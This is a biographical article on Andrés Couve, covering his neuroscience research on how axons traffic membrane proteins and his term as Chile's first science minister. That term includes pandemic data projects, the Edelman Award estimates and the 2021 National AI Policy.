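# Andrés Couve, neuroscientist and Chile's first Minister of Science

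## Education and research on how nerve cells move proteins, 1986 to 2020

Andrés Couve is a cell biologist who served as Chile's first Minister of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation from 17 December 2018 to 11 March 2022. During his term, in October 2021, Chile presented its first National AI Policy, which covers ten years. Before entering politics, he spent about twenty years in laboratories, mostly studying how a nerve cell controls the proteins in its outer membrane and moves them far from the cell's centre.

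### Training and posts

Couve studied biology at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in Santiago from 1986 to 1991, then did a doctorate in cell biology at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York from 1992 to 1997. Couve's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists Jeanne Hirsch and Jeffrey Gerst as his thesis supervisors. He then worked as a postdoctoral fellow in Stephen Moss's laboratory at University College London until 2003. A travelling fellowship from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, supported him for the first two years.

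He was back in Chile by 2004. According to *Andrés Oscar Couve Correa*, his profile at Chile's National Research and Development Agency (ANID), he spent a year at a research centre in the southern city of Valdivia and joined the Faculty of Medicine of the Universidad de Chile as an assistant professor in 2005. He became associate professor in 2009 and full professor in 2012, by which time he was also directing the Biomedical Neuroscience Institute (BNI), a research centre at the university. By his own count, he trained seven postdoctoral fellows and sixteen doctoral students between 2004 and 2022. Several are first authors of the work described below.

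### Why a long axon is a problem

A nerve cell has a cell body, which holds the nucleus and makes most of the cell's proteins; branches called dendrites, which receive signals; and an axon, the long fibre that carries signals away. Axons in the human sciatic nerve, which serves the leg, can be up to a metre long. In *The Golgi apparatus* (2025), a review of how neurons process and sort proteins, Subkhangulova and Mikhaylova note that the axon branches of a single dopamine-producing neuron in the midbrain total more than four metres. The membrane at the far end of an axon needs a steady supply of receptors, which detect chemical signals, and of ion channels, which let charged atoms through.

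Cells deliver such proteins through the secretory pathway. A membrane protein starts at the endoplasmic reticulum (ER), a network of membrane tubes and sheets, where it folds and receives its first sugars. It then passes through the ER–Golgi intermediate compartment into the Golgi apparatus, a stack of flattened sacs whose enzymes modify those sugars. On the exit side of the stack, the trans-Golgi network sorts finished proteins into vesicles, small membrane bubbles that carry them to different parts of the cell surface.

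Most of a neuron's Golgi sits beside the nucleus. On the standard account, a channel destined for the tip of an axon gets all its processing in the cell body before motor proteins carry it in a vesicle along a track. *Endoplasmic Reticulum Sorting and Kinesin-1 Command the Targeting of Axonal GABAB Receptors* (Valdés, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2012) gives the speed of fast transport in axons as about one micrometre a second, so a metre takes about twelve days. Couve's laboratory in Santiago spent more than a decade looking for evidence of an alternative, that the axon does part of the processing itself, close to where it needs the protein.

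### The GABA-B receptor

His best-known result from London concerned how the GABA-B receptor signals, not yet how neurons transport it. GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and it produces slow inhibition through this receptor. The receptor has two subunits. GABA binds to GABAB1, and GABAB2 then activates a G protein, a molecular switch on the inside of the membrane. Part of the G protein opens potassium channels, potassium flows out, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire. If GABA stays around, the potassium current fades, which physiologists call desensitization.

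In a 2002 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Couve, Moss and colleagues reported that a single amino acid helps control the fading. It is the serine at position 892 of GABAB2, in the protein's tail inside the cell. When the enzyme protein kinase A attaches a phosphate group to that serine, the current fades less. This was a surprise because phosphorylation more often shuts down receptors of this family.

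Two years later, Fairfax, Pitcher and colleagues published *Phosphorylation and Chronic Agonist Treatment Atypically Modulate GABAB Receptor Cell Surface Stability*, a study of the receptors in cultured neurons. Couve was a co-author and had co-supervised Benjamin Fairfax's thesis. Many receptors move into the cell when a drug activates them, but GABA-B receptors stayed at the surface even when exposed to baclofen, a drug that mimics GABA. Long exposure to baclofen made the cells break down more receptors, and this loss was accompanied by less phosphate on serine 892. Activating protein kinase A reduced the loss. These results suggest that the phosphate keeps receptors at the surface.

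Later work did not overturn the mechanism but showed that it is one control among several. Turecek, Schwenk and colleagues (2014), in *Auxiliary GABAB Receptor Subunits Uncouple G Protein βγ Subunits from Effector Channels*, class it among the slow processes, which take minutes to hours. They studied a much faster one that depends on KCTD12, a small protein attached to GABAB2. In hamster cells containing KCTD12, the potassium current fell by about 89 percent within a minute of constant baclofen, but it dropped only slightly in cells without KCTD12. Adelfinger (2014), in *Modulation of GABAB Receptor Signaling by Associated Proteins and Phosphorylation*, a doctoral thesis from Basel, reports that phosphate on serine 892 also slows the fast fading, by shifting the position of KCTD12 on the receptor, and that KCTD12 in turn promotes the phosphorylation. The serine that Couve's group identified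 therefore matters on both time scales.

How strongly a neuron responds to GABA also depends on how many receptors reach each part of it, and Couve's research in Santiago turned to this question. GABAB1 comes in two common versions. GABAB1a enters both axons and dendrites, while GABAB1b stays out of the axon. They differ only in a pair of folded segments at one end of GABAB1a, and earlier experiments had shown that these segments alone can send a protein into the axon. Nobody knew where in the secretory pathway the two versions were sorted.

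Valdés and colleagues tested this by making cultured neurons from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, produce a mutant protein that blocks export from the Golgi. Complete receptors no longer reached the cell surface, so delivery there requires the Golgi. But GABAB1a still appeared in the axon, and GABAB1b still did not. The cell must therefore separate the two versions at or before the Golgi, not in the vesicles that leave it. The team got the same result for GABAB1 in neurons from mice that make the subunit at close to natural levels, which answers the objection that excess artificial protein had spilled into the axon.

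Inside the axon, GABAB1a lay mostly in the ER. Of 259 fluorescent spots, 19 percent moved, at speeds typical of kinesin-1, a motor protein that moves along the cell's internal tracks. To test kinesin's role, the researchers added a fragment of it that can bind cargo but cannot move, and so competes with the working motors. They then compared the subunit's brightness in axons and dendrites.

| What the team tracked | Axon-to-dendrite ratio, normal | With kinesin-1 blocked |
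|---|---|---|
| GABAB1a | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| GABAB1a without its inner tail | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| GABAB2 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A marker for the ER itself | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The block left almost no GABAB1a in the axon but did not move the ER. In the second row, removing the subunit's tail, the part that faces the motor, made little difference, so some other protein spanning the ER membrane probably links the subunit to the motor. Valdés and colleagues did not identify it. Each GABAB1a ratio comes from only 9 to 12 neurons, though a tenfold drop is hard to attribute to chance. The idea that sorting can start this early still has some support. *A voyage from the ER* (2023), a perspective article from Utrecht University, treats the trans-Golgi network as the main sorting hub but allows that sorting may begin in the ER.

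The 2012 result left open how GABAB1a reaches the cell surface. The subunit enters the axon inside the ER, before any Golgi processing, but the receptor needs the Golgi to reach the surface. Either the subunit goes back to the cell body or something in the axon processes it in place of the Golgi. Valdés and colleagues saw a small fraction of the subunit moving together with the compartment that relays proteins between the ER and the Golgi. This suggested a local route, but they wrote that they needed more functional evidence to prove one.

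### The cold sensor and the dispute over a local route

Couve addressed the doubts in *Golgi bypass for local delivery of axonal proteins, fact or fiction?* (2018), a review he wrote with Carolina González and Víctor Hugo Cornejo. Nobody had found a stacked Golgi in an axon, or the classic form of ER, studded with the ribosomes that build proteins, and this counted against a local route. But axons do contain smooth ER, parts of the protein-making machinery, and the messenger RNAs (working copies of genes) for membrane proteins, which supported the idea. The three also considered whether unconventional organelles might replace the missing Golgi.

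That title could refer to either of two claims. In the strict sense, Golgi bypass means that a protein travels from the ER to the cell surface without passing through any Golgi. The weaker claim is that the protein skips the main Golgi beside the nucleus, and small Golgi-like bodies scattered along the fibre process it instead. The laboratory's next large experiment bears on the weaker claim.

Cornejo, González and colleagues (2020), in *Non-conventional Axonal Organelles Control TRPM8 Ion Channel Trafficking and Peripheral Cold Sensing*, chose to study TRPM8, a protein whose delivery they could infer from an animal's behaviour. This ion channel opens in response to cold or menthol and is the main cold sensor in the nerves of the skin and the eye. It works at the nerve ending, far from the cell body. The team labelled TRPM8 in the sciatic nerves of mice and found that 58 percent of the labelled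 particles overlapped with a marker for the trans-Golgi network. They also found Golgi satellites all along these axons. These tiny organelles, previously known from dendrites, carry some Golgi proteins but lack the Golgi's stacked structure.

Next they used the drug golgicide A to block GBF1, a protein that keeps the Golgi working. In cultured neurons, half an hour of the drug reduced the number of TRPM8 particles in the axon but had no measurable effect in the cell body. In nerve segments cut from the animal, TRPM8 built up in the satellites and related compartments, as if stuck partway.

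The most informative recordings came from nerve endings in the cornea that had been cut off from their cell bodies, so any effect of golgicide A there was local. Twenty minutes of the drug lowered the endings' background firing and their response to cold, and both recovered when the researchers washed it out. Two drugs that stop protein synthesis had no such effect, which means the endings were using channels already present in the axon rather than channels newly made there.

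Finally, the team experimented on living mice. They engineered RAB6, a protein that sits on Golgi satellites and helps vesicles move, to clump under blue light. They lit the mice's hind paws from below for 30 minutes, then put the mice on a plate at 0°C. The treated mice took longer to jump than controls. In a second test, at 10°C, the light reversed the extra sensitivity to cold that menthol produces. Reactions to a hot plate did not change, so the mice had not simply become numb or slow.

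The groups were small, with six to ten mice each, and Cornejo and colleagues acknowledge that golgicide A may also act on two proteins related to GBF1. RAB6 is also found on vesicles from an ordinary Golgi, so the behavioural test alone cannot distinguish a local organelle from vesicles sent out by the cell body. The corneal recordings are stronger evidence on that point. Together, the experiments are good evidence that axons manage the last stages of protein delivery on their own. They do not show that a protein skips Golgi-type processing altogether, and if anything they suggest that axons contain a dispersed Golgi.

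The evidence for satellites in axons, which came only from nerves outside the brain when Cornejo's paper appeared, has since grown. In *Myosin VI controls localization of golgi satellites at active presynaptic boutons*, Hertrich, Han and colleagues (2025) found them along the whole axon in rat hippocampal neurons, about three to four in every ten micrometres. The researchers fed the cells chemically tagged sugars, and 45 to 53 percent of the axonal satellites, depending on the sugar, took up the tag, not far below the share in dendrites. The satellites also tended to halt at active synapses, where one would expect demand for new membrane proteins. The researchers could not tell which proteins get their sugars there, or whether satellites form on the spot or arrive from the cell body.

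Strict bypass has gained less support, at least in axons. Subkhangulova and Mikhaylova wrote in December 2025 that it might explain why some proteins at the neuronal surface lack mature sugars, citing the 2018 review, but that its mechanisms and conditions are obscure. Marina Mikhaylova is hardly hostile to this line of research, since she helped to discover Golgi satellites and is also an author of the hippocampal study. Other researchers sound more confident. The review *The ER–Golgi intermediate compartment* points to hundreds of proteins that still reach the neuronal surface when a drug blocks traffic from the ER to the Golgi, but its clearest examples come from dendrites. *An axon-intrinsic loop restricts nerve regeneration through axonal protein synthesis* treats it as established that axons have working equivalents of the ER and the Golgi.

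A clean test of what the satellites do would remove them and leave the main Golgi alone, but no one can do that yet. The treatments researchers have used to change the number of satellites in dendrites also disturb the Golgi in the cell body. Subkhangulova and Mikhaylova give this as a reason to treat the evidence for the satellites' function as indirect.

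## From institute director to minister, 2010 to early 2020

Alongside his research on axons, Couve worked increasingly on how Chile organises and pays for science. According to ANID's profile of him, he sat on a panel from 2007 to 2009 that assessed biology proposals for FONDECYT, the country's main fund for basic research. He directed the BNI from 2010 until he entered the government in 2018.

### The institute and its public programmes

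BNI researchers study the nervous system at every level from molecules to whole animals, and some work on neurological and psychiatric disease, according to Universidad de Chile's *RAKIDUAM*. Couve was a principal investigator on the Millennium Science Initiative grant that supported the institute from 2011 to 2018.

The institute also tried to reach people outside science. Its education website, Loligo, has an interactive comic, games about neuroscience, documentaries and short films, some from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity. Mentes Transformadoras ("Transforming Minds") was a public meeting at which six scientists, three of them Nobel laureates, talked about the value of science. Couve lists himself as scientific producer of both the website and the meeting. In 2017 SOFOFA, a federation of Chilean industry, gave him a prize for connecting science and business,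 and the next year he joined the board of its innovation group.

From 2015 to 2017 he was also president of the Chilean Society for Cell Biology. In those years researchers marched over funding, and the government began to draft a law to create a science ministry.

### How CONICYT funded research

CONICYT gave out money mainly through competitions, about 60 a year, with some 3,000 outside evaluators. According to its *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2018* (2019), the commission had a budget of 348 billion pesos in 2018 and received 14,648 applications. Of these, 12,744 met the entry rules and 3,904 won funding, or about 31 percent of the eligible ones. FONDECYT paid for 1,162 new projects: 518 for established researchers, 363 for researchers starting out and 281 for postdoctoral fellows. CONICYT also awarded 2,152 new postgraduate scholarships and supported 42 research centres.

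Scientists objected to how little funding there was and how the state managed it. One argued in a Universidad de Chile magazine that CONICYT could no longer manage science for the whole country because essentially the same team now had to run many more funds.

### The 2015 commission

President Michelle Bachelet set up a commission called Ciencia para el Desarrollo de Chile ("Science for Chile's Development"), which first met in January 2015 and delivered its report that July. Gonzalo Rivas chaired the commission, and Couve was one of its 38 members. Couve sat on three of its four subcommittees, those on strengthening science, the culture of innovation and public institutions.

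The Comisión Presidencial Ciencia para el Desarrollo de Chile set goals for 2030 and estimated their cost in its 2015 report, *Un sueño compartido para el futuro de Chile*.

| Measure | Around 2015 | Goal or projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers per 1,000 workers, full-time equivalent | about 1 | 2.7 |
| Public spending on science, technology and innovation | $753 million | $2.87 billion |
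| Private share of research spending | 35% | 50% |
| Firms that innovate technologically | 18.8% (2012) | 30% |
| Medium- and high-technology exports | about $6 billion | $30 billion |

The spending row excludes scholarships and major equipment, so total spending would have been higher. The members also wanted 30 percent of public research money to go to a short list of national priorities.

They agreed that Chile needed a science ministry but disagreed on how to arrange the institutions around it, so they printed two schemes, each with the names of its supporters. Couve was among the 24 who backed the "integrated model", in which one ministry would direct policy for science, technology and innovation.

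Supporters of that model saw several faults in the existing system. The Ministry of Education oversaw CONICYT, and the Ministry of Economy oversaw CORFO, the state's business development agency. A committee of ministers was supposed to coordinate the two but seldom met. Officials tended to respond to each new problem with a new funding scheme. By 2015 there were more than 160, and agency staff spent their time judging proposals and checking reports. The Millennium Science Initiative, which funded Couve's institute, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, although it was better suited to CONICYT. No minister was responsible for science as a whole, and the model's supporters saw this as one of the main reasons science had a low budget.

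Bachelet had met the same disagreement in 2013, when her team wrote her government programme. On receiving the report, she told the audience that the team had failed to settle the question of institutions (transcript in Bachelet, 2015, *Discurso de S.E. la Presidenta de la República, Michelle Bachelet*).

Three months later, on 29 October 2015, CONICYT's president, Francisco Brieva, resigned. He had served on the commission and favoured the same model as Couve. According to Physics Today's *Chilean researchers protest lack of science funding* (2015), he left because the government would not consider his proposals for more funding, at a time when Chile invested less than 0.5 percent of its GDP in science. He was the third CONICYT president to leave in four years. Scientists published an open letter demanding a ministry, and on 12 November about 2,500 researchers, technicians and students marched,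 according to Fundación Ciencia & Vida.

### From the bill to the law of August 2018

Bachelet's bill reached the Senate on 23 January 2017. Couve attended the signing and, in remarks carried by Mediabanco, called the planned ministry agile and modern but pointed out that it largely left out innovation, which the commission had wanted to include. He also described the ministry as a means, not an end. He thought it would serve to bring order to long-term investment, and that it needed money to invest to do this.

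Congress passed the law under Bachelet's successor, Sebastián Piñera, and the government published it in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial, on 13 August 2018 as *Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*. The law kept the division that Couve had criticised. The science ministry took charge of research, the training of researchers, and research-based innovation up to the point where a product goes on sale. Business innovation and entrepreneurship stayed with the Ministry of Economy and CORFO, and higher education with the Ministry of Education.

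The law also separated policy from the handling of grants. The ministry designs the funding programmes and can set their criteria, while ANID, the new agency, runs the competitions. ANID's director awards the grants, but only on a proposal from expert committees. The ministry works outside Santiago through regional offices, which the minister groups into at most five large zones. Eight people from outside central government advise the minister, and a separate council advises the president on long-term strategy. Each government must issue a national science policy for its own term.

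### The appointment

The new ministry still had no minister on 2 November 2018, when the rectors of 27 universities protested against a planned cut of more than 32 billion pesos, or 4.6 percent, in science and technology funding for 2019. In CRUCH's *The Council of Rectors expresses its concern about the 2019 Budget* (2018), they put Chile's investment at 0.36 percent of GDP, asked for a gradual rise to 1 percent over ten years, and doubted that the government could get the new ministry running on such a budget.

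Piñera named Couve minister on 17 December 2018, with Carolina Torrealba, also a cell biologist, as undersecretary. Torrealba had directed the Millennium Science Initiative and in 2015 had contributed to the subcommittee on the culture of innovation, of which Couve was a member. Researchers were hopeful, according to Chemistry World's *Long awaited head installed at Chile's new science ministry*, only weeks after they had warned the president about his "surprise" cuts. Fundación Ciencia & Vida's *Carolina Torrealba, Former Member of the Board of our Foundation* (2019) also welcomed the choice of two life scientists, though the foundation was not neutral, since Torrealba had served on its board.

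Couve set out his aim in a text published in English by Blueberries Consulting as *Andrés Couve, Minister of Science, Technology, Innovation and Knowledge*. He wrote that knowledge had to be at the centre of Chile's model of development, and that a ministry would not put it there unless attitudes to science also changed. He wanted to tie research to business, schools and culture. He also addressed his fellow scientists, arguing that those unwilling to discuss what their research was useful for were not ready to receive public funds.

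Couve asked scientists to have a reason for their work that they could give to the people paying for it. The reason did not have to be commercial. He said that his own laboratory had produced no patents and created no jobs, and that he had always felt at ease spending public money on it.

### Building the ministry

Couve had been minister for more than nine months when the ministry legally began to operate on 1 October 2019. His team first had to draw up staffing rules for the ministry and for ANID, and the government published them in September. Torrealba's appointment took formal effect on 9 September. At the end of the year the ministry's central office, the undersecretariat, had 34 staff and nine contractors, according to the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*.

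CONICYT then became ANID. Explora, CONICYT's programme for bringing science to schools and the public, moved into the ministry itself rather than the agency on 1 January 2020. So did the Innovation Division of the Ministry of Economy, along with its programmes for research and development, technology transfer and science-based innovation. Piñera had announced the division's transfer in March 2019. This went some way towards the integrated model, but support for ordinary business innovation did not move. In 2020 the ministry had a budget of about 431 billion pesos and 412 employees.

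Couve's international work in 2019 focused mainly on climate. He argued for a larger role for science in climate negotiations and took part in COP25, the United Nations summit that Chile presided over that December.

### The first national science policy

The law required the ministry to issue a national policy within six months of opening, and the decree is dated 31 March 2020, just before the deadline. To prepare the policy, the ministry consulted 1,027 people, most of them in working groups around the country. The Diario Oficial did not publish the text until 27 October, under the title *Aprueba "Política Nacional de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación"* (2020).

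In the policy the government judged Chilean research to be productive and of good quality but small, fragmented, concentrated in the centre and without strategic direction. It proposed to work along four lines:

- **Links with society:** a division for science and society, with Explora and a new programme called Ciencia Pública.
- **Future:** a pilot office to anticipate technological change and draft the National AI Policy, a climate change observatory, and a foundation to manage astronomical data.
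- **Strengthening research and innovation:** a national plan for research centres, a plan for training and employing researchers, and more research capacity in the regions.
- **Institutional capacity:** public bodies able to support all this.

The accompanying action plan for 2020 to 2022 contained 114 initiatives, of which 27 were new, 70 already existed and 17 were existing ones that the government meant to change or strengthen. This was still progress for a first policy, because nobody had previously gathered these programmes under a single plan. Time was the greater difficulty, since the resolution approving the plan, in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Plan de Acción para la Implementación de la Política Nacional* (2021), dates from 15 January 2021 and left the government fourteen months to carry it out.

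### Money, grants and working conditions

The ministry responded to the complaint about low spending with its 2020 budget, the first the government had drawn up for science as a single sector. Projected spending was 6.2 percent above the 2019 budget law, about twice the 3 percent real growth in overall public spending. Some of the increase may have come from programmes transferred from the Ministry of Economy. The comparison also starts from 2019, the year of the cut that the rectors had protested.

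Critics disputed that the trend had turned. In January 2021, Fundación Progresa's *Propuestas Progresistas para el Desarrollo de la Ciencia y la Innovación* cited research by Andrés Zahler and Rodrigo Balbontín that had found a 9.2 percent fall in the budget for science, technology and investment. Zahler had served with Couve on the 2015 commission. The two percentages need not conflict, because the ministry was comparing its own planned spending with a single earlier year. By either figure, spending remained well below the 1 percent of GDP that the rectors wanted.

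Couve also argued that the state should not be the only one to pay for research. He told Orellana (2021), in *Tenemos excelente capacidad científica, pero vinculación limitada con el sector privado*, that Chile had excellent scientists with few links to companies, and he called on industry to support research.

In October 2019, within weeks of the ministry's opening, mass protests over inequality broke out across Chile. Not every scientist thought a bigger budget was the right demand. One researcher, Gutiérrez, asked in Scientific American (2019) what an increase would be for if ten or fifteen large centres kept publishing and the rest of the country stayed the same. Couve had asked his colleagues much the same question when he took office.

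The ministry tried to improve the management of grants by reorganising. In September 2020 Couve presented the advisory council that the law required, which he expected to help modernise ANID, according to Mediabanco. The agency also gained a single unit for all research centres, which aligned the dates of their competitions and let them compete to renew their funding. These changes could spare applicants some paperwork and uncertainty, but could do little about the odds of winning a grant, which depend on how much money there is to award.

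Researchers also objected to insecure employment. In 2015 some organised as Ciencia con Contrato ("Science with a Contract"), and a group at the Universidad Austral in Valdivia joined their protest, complaining in Diario UACh of precarious working conditions. The ministry responded in its national plan for research centres, launched in 2020. New competition rules included measures to regularise the conditions of researchers at the centres and required applicants to submit a gender equity plan. The gender equity requirement followed from the ministry's diagnosis in 2019, when women led 25 percent of FONDECYT projects and 17 percent of the country's centres of excellence. Both rules applied to centres seeking funds under the plan, so they did not directly help researchers on short contracts elsewhere in universities.

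## Pandemic data and the first National AI Policy, 2020 to March 2022

Chile recorded its first case of COVID-19 on 3 March 2020, five months after the science ministry opened. The Ministry of Health ran the response and collected the figures. Couve's ministry took on the narrower job of putting those figures into a form that researchers could use.

### The open database

Couve brought health officials and academics together in March 2020. According to the science ministry's minutes (MinCiencia, *Acta 25 de Marzo*, 2020), a meeting on 25 March included epidemiologists and statisticians from the Ministry of Health and researchers from a school of public health and a data institute. The group then met about once a week. On 13 April the science ministry told members that an open database was online (MinCiencia, *Informe 1 Submesa Datos COVID19*, 2020).

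Much of the work was tidying up existing data. Staff took the numbers in the health ministry's daily report and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, according to MinCiencia's *Informe 2 Submesa Datos COVID19* (2020). MinCiencia's *Informe # 3 Submesa de Datos COVID-19* (2020) lists 62 datasets by 22 September, including cases by municipality, intensive-care patients by region, tests, ventilators, air travel and air quality. Cases by municipality start on 30 March, but deaths by municipality start only on 12 June. By March 2021 the database had more than 80 categories of data, and a program on Twitter announced each update, according to Mediabanco.

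After leaving office, Couve told the design magazine Base that the government had been divided over whether to make its pandemic data public. One side wanted to keep the data for internal use. The other, which he backed as science minister, wanted everyone to work from the same public data so that outsiders could check conclusions and reproduce models. He did not say who had argued for keeping the data internal.

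Many people outside the government still did not think the data was very open. El Periodista's *Datos en Tiempo de Coronavirus* (2020) argued in April that the science ministry should publish aggregated data as well as convert PDFs, and that the health ministry should count tests on the day laboratories did them, not the day it announced them. In May the Chilean Society of Epidemiology objected in a letter that the health ministry was reporting only people with symptoms to the World Health Organization, which made the total too low. The government regretted the letter, saying it encouraged people to suspect a lack of transparency, according to El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Sociedad de Epidemiología pide corregir datos sobre el covid-19* (2020).

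Universidad de Chile's *Libertad de expresión en Chile* (2020) reports that the media and other organisations demanded more detailed data and the criteria behind quarantines. Other critics compared Chile unfavourably with Colombia, Argentina and Mexico, which had used their official open-data platforms.

Most of these complaints concerned the Ministry of Health, which held the original records. Couve's ministry could reorganise and republish the data it received, but it could not correct a faulty count. By October 2020 prosecutors were investigating how the government had handled the data. That month, Couve admitted to problems of trust and communication in an interview with El Mercurio de Antofagasta, *Hemos tenido problemas de comunicación, de confianza* (2020). In reply to scientists who felt ignored, he said that a mature scientific community ought to be critical and that its demands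 had several times led to the release of new data. The ministry did expand the database over those months. In July, for example, it added probable and unreported cases and the share of positive tests.

In the same interview, Couve discussed a cut that angered researchers, the government's suspension of the 2021 competition for Becas Chile, which pays for postgraduate study abroad. He said the suspension protected FONDECYT, research centres and scholarships within Chile, all of which would make awards at 2020 levels. He added that 16 of the 20 foreign universities most popular with Chilean students were completely closed, and that more than 2,000 current scholars would keep their funding. He called the decision difficult, having often been one of those asking for more money.

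### Phone data, quarantines and intensive care

In the most ambitious use of the data, the two ministries worked with Entel, Chile's largest telecommunications company, and the Instituto Sistemas Complejos de Ingeniería (ISCI), an engineering and economics research centre. *Analytics Saves Lives during the Covid Crisis in Chile*, by Basso, Goic and colleagues, is the team's own account of the project.

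At first, Chile locked down individual municipalities, so officials needed to know quickly whether people in a particular area were staying at home. Case numbers were too delayed for this purpose. By the end of May 2020, 85 percent of confirmations came more than a week after the first symptoms.

Phone data gave a faster signal. Each time a phone connected to the network, Entel could estimate its position from the antennas nearby. The team treated a phone's position between 9 and 11 at night as its owner's home, and its usual position during two blocks of weekday working hours as where the owner spent the day. They then added up the phones by census zone, an area with 3,661 residents on average. The resulting table showed how many people travelled from each zone to every other, but no individual journeys.

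Compared with the first week of March, movement fell by 40 to 50 percent in richer municipalities but by only 20 to 25 percent in poorer ones. Because municipalities entered lockdown on different dates, the team could separate the effect of a lockdown from citywide changes. Under local lockdowns, high-income areas still cut their movement about twice as much as the rest. This helped explain why quarantines had worked badly in poorer districts, and Basso and colleagues suggested that food and financial support might do more there. The ministry added the phone data to its open database in August 2020.

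The intensive-care forecasts relied mainly on health data. In early May 2020 the Ministry of Health took control of all public and private intensive-care beds, and by mid-May more than 95 percent of those in Santiago were full. On 12 May the government asked ISCI for forecasts and received the first within 24 hours.

The forecast relied mainly on a model that moved patients through three states: infectious with symptoms, critically ill and in need of a bed, and discharged. The researchers estimated how likely each step was and how long it would take. They averaged this model's results with those of several statistical and machine-learning models, but always included it because doctors found it easy to understand. In the first wave the forecasts were off by an average of 4 percent one week ahead and 9 percent two weeks ahead. Couve reported each forecast to Piñera and his crisis committee.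 The number of intensive-care beds rose from 1,563 before the pandemic to 3,102 at the peak of the first wave and 4,538 at the peak of the second.

Two other tools followed. The first was an index that health workers used to decide where to put mobile testing stations. It combined the estimated share of infected people among those entering a zone with the number of infected arrivals relative to the zone's area, so a zone ranked high only if both were high. The second was a survey of antibodies in vaccinated people at 29 stations around the country. It found that antibodies faded within months in people who had received the Sinovac vaccine, which supported the government's decision to start giving boosters in August 2021.

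### The estimates behind the Edelman Award

On 4 April 2022, less than a month after Couve left office, the project won the Franz Edelman Award from INFORMS, an international association for operations research. The prize went to ISCI, Entel and the two ministries, according to Marca Chile's *#Global Chile* (2022). According to Entel's *Franz Edelman Award 2022* (2022), the project saved over $200 million and prevented more than 65,000 infections and at least 2,800 deaths. In Diario de Los Andes' *Chile gana premio internacional por el desarrollo de herramientas analíticas*, Leonardo Basso, ISCI's director and the first author of the team's paper, gave the same figures and called the number of lives saved a conservative estimate.

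The figures come from the project team itself, which included staff from Entel and both ministries. For each tool, the team imagined what would have happened without it and counted the difference.

| Tool | Deaths avoided | Comparison the team used |
|---|---|---|
| Movement reports | 189 to 371 | Compliance with lockdowns 5 or 10 percent lower for ten weeks |
| Targeted testing | 296 to 448 | The same tests spread at random, or no such testing |
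| Intensive-care forecasts | 467 to 1,017 | Forecasts with 5 or 10 percent more error |
| Antibody survey | 300 to 1,100 | Boosters two or three months later |
| Total | 1,252 to 2,936 | |

The total for infections ranges from 29,305 to 65,386. Both publicised health figures are therefore near the top of their ranges, and the team labels the top "less conservative". The lower estimate of deaths is less than half of 2,800.

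The team's financial estimate is more cautious, ranging from $290.6 million to $416.2 million. Most of that, at least $236 million, comes from pooled testing, which has little to do with phones or forecasts. In pooled testing, a laboratory mixes several samples and tests them individually only if the mixture is positive. The team assumed that each avoided test would have cost $31.25.

Some of the comparisons also favor the tools. Nobody measured whether the movement reports made people stay at home, and Basso and colleagues acknowledge that the reports' contribution is hard to isolate. They credit the antibody survey only "in part" for the early boosters, yet count the whole benefit of having them early. The accuracy of the bed forecasts is better supported, because the team could check them against the number of beds hospitals needed. The tools were very probably useful, but the number of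 lives they saved is a rough guess.

### How the ministry made the AI policy

Piñera asked for a national policy on artificial intelligence in August 2019, before the science ministry had formally opened. Earlier that year, Couve's team and two other ministries had compared other countries' strategies and found more than 30 AI projects in Chilean public services, some running and some in design. In September the ministry set up a panel of 12 experts. The same month, a Senate committee presented its own document arguing for a strategy, and two academics who had led its drafting joined the panel. This chronology comes from Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the decree that contains the policy.

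The ministry planned to launch the policy in April 2020. According to the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025), the protests that began in October 2019 and then the pandemic delayed it, but the extra time allowed a much wider consultation.

The ministry published a provisional outline and invited anyone to contribute. More than 1,300 people did, many of them through some 70 self-organised groups. Another 400 attended meetings held in every region, and more than 5,300 took part in 15 online seminars. Some accounts give the figure of 1,300, which covers only the open call, while "over 7,000" covers all three activities. About three-quarters of the larger figure were seminar participants, and the seminars were partly meant to teach people about AI. Salud Digital's *Chile presented its first National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) gives a total of more than 7,500, and the preamble to the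 decree gives more than 8,000. The decree's own itemised counts add up to little more than 7,200, even with the people who later commented on the draft.

Only 209 people responded to the ministry's public consultation on the draft policy, which ran from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. According to MinCiencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), 71 percent of them were men, about half lived in the Santiago region and 59 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate. Nobody replied from three regions, including Antofagasta, the centre of the mining north. The responses still changed the text. The draft had put technological infrastructure first, and some respondents objected that this ranked equipment above people. The ministry moved training to the front and added an objective to retrain workers throughout the country.

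In June 2021 a committee of ministers agreed to oversee the policy once it was in force. The decree is dated 20 September. Couve and Torrealba presented the policy on 28 October, and the official gazette published it on 3 December.

### What the policy contains

The policy sets goals for 2031 and has three parts. The first, on enabling factors, covers the trained people, infrastructure and data a country needs before it can use AI. The ministry cited an estimate that Chile was short of about 65,000 digital professionals a year. One measure was a working group of public bodies and companies to bring AI into the courses of technical and professional institutes, which taught 44 percent of undergraduates in 2017.

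The part on development and adoption covers research, new companies and the use of AI by business and the state. While the policy was still a draft, Andrea Rodríguez, a computer scientist on the expert panel, described one of its measures, a road map the government would draw up for improving public services with AI, starting with the state's purchasing system (Rodríguez, in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*).

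The last part covers ethics, law and social effects, including consumer protection, intellectual property, gender and employment. In it, the government asked for faster progress on a new data protection law and wanted a specialised agency to enforce it.

The National AI Policy included 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives. Couve acknowledged at the launch that some of these were recommendations and others were already under way.

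### Couve's views and the question of money

In interviews for the launch, Couve argued that the northern hemisphere had led the debate on AI and that the debate lacked a view from the south. He said that AI was going to make decisions and that these had to reflect the country's values and character. He wanted algorithms to be transparent and their decisions explainable, and he wanted to prevent bias. He also noted that Chileans saw job losses as one of the main risks. His answer was to work with the labour and economy ministries and CORFO on training courses, support for new businesses and certificates for AI skills.

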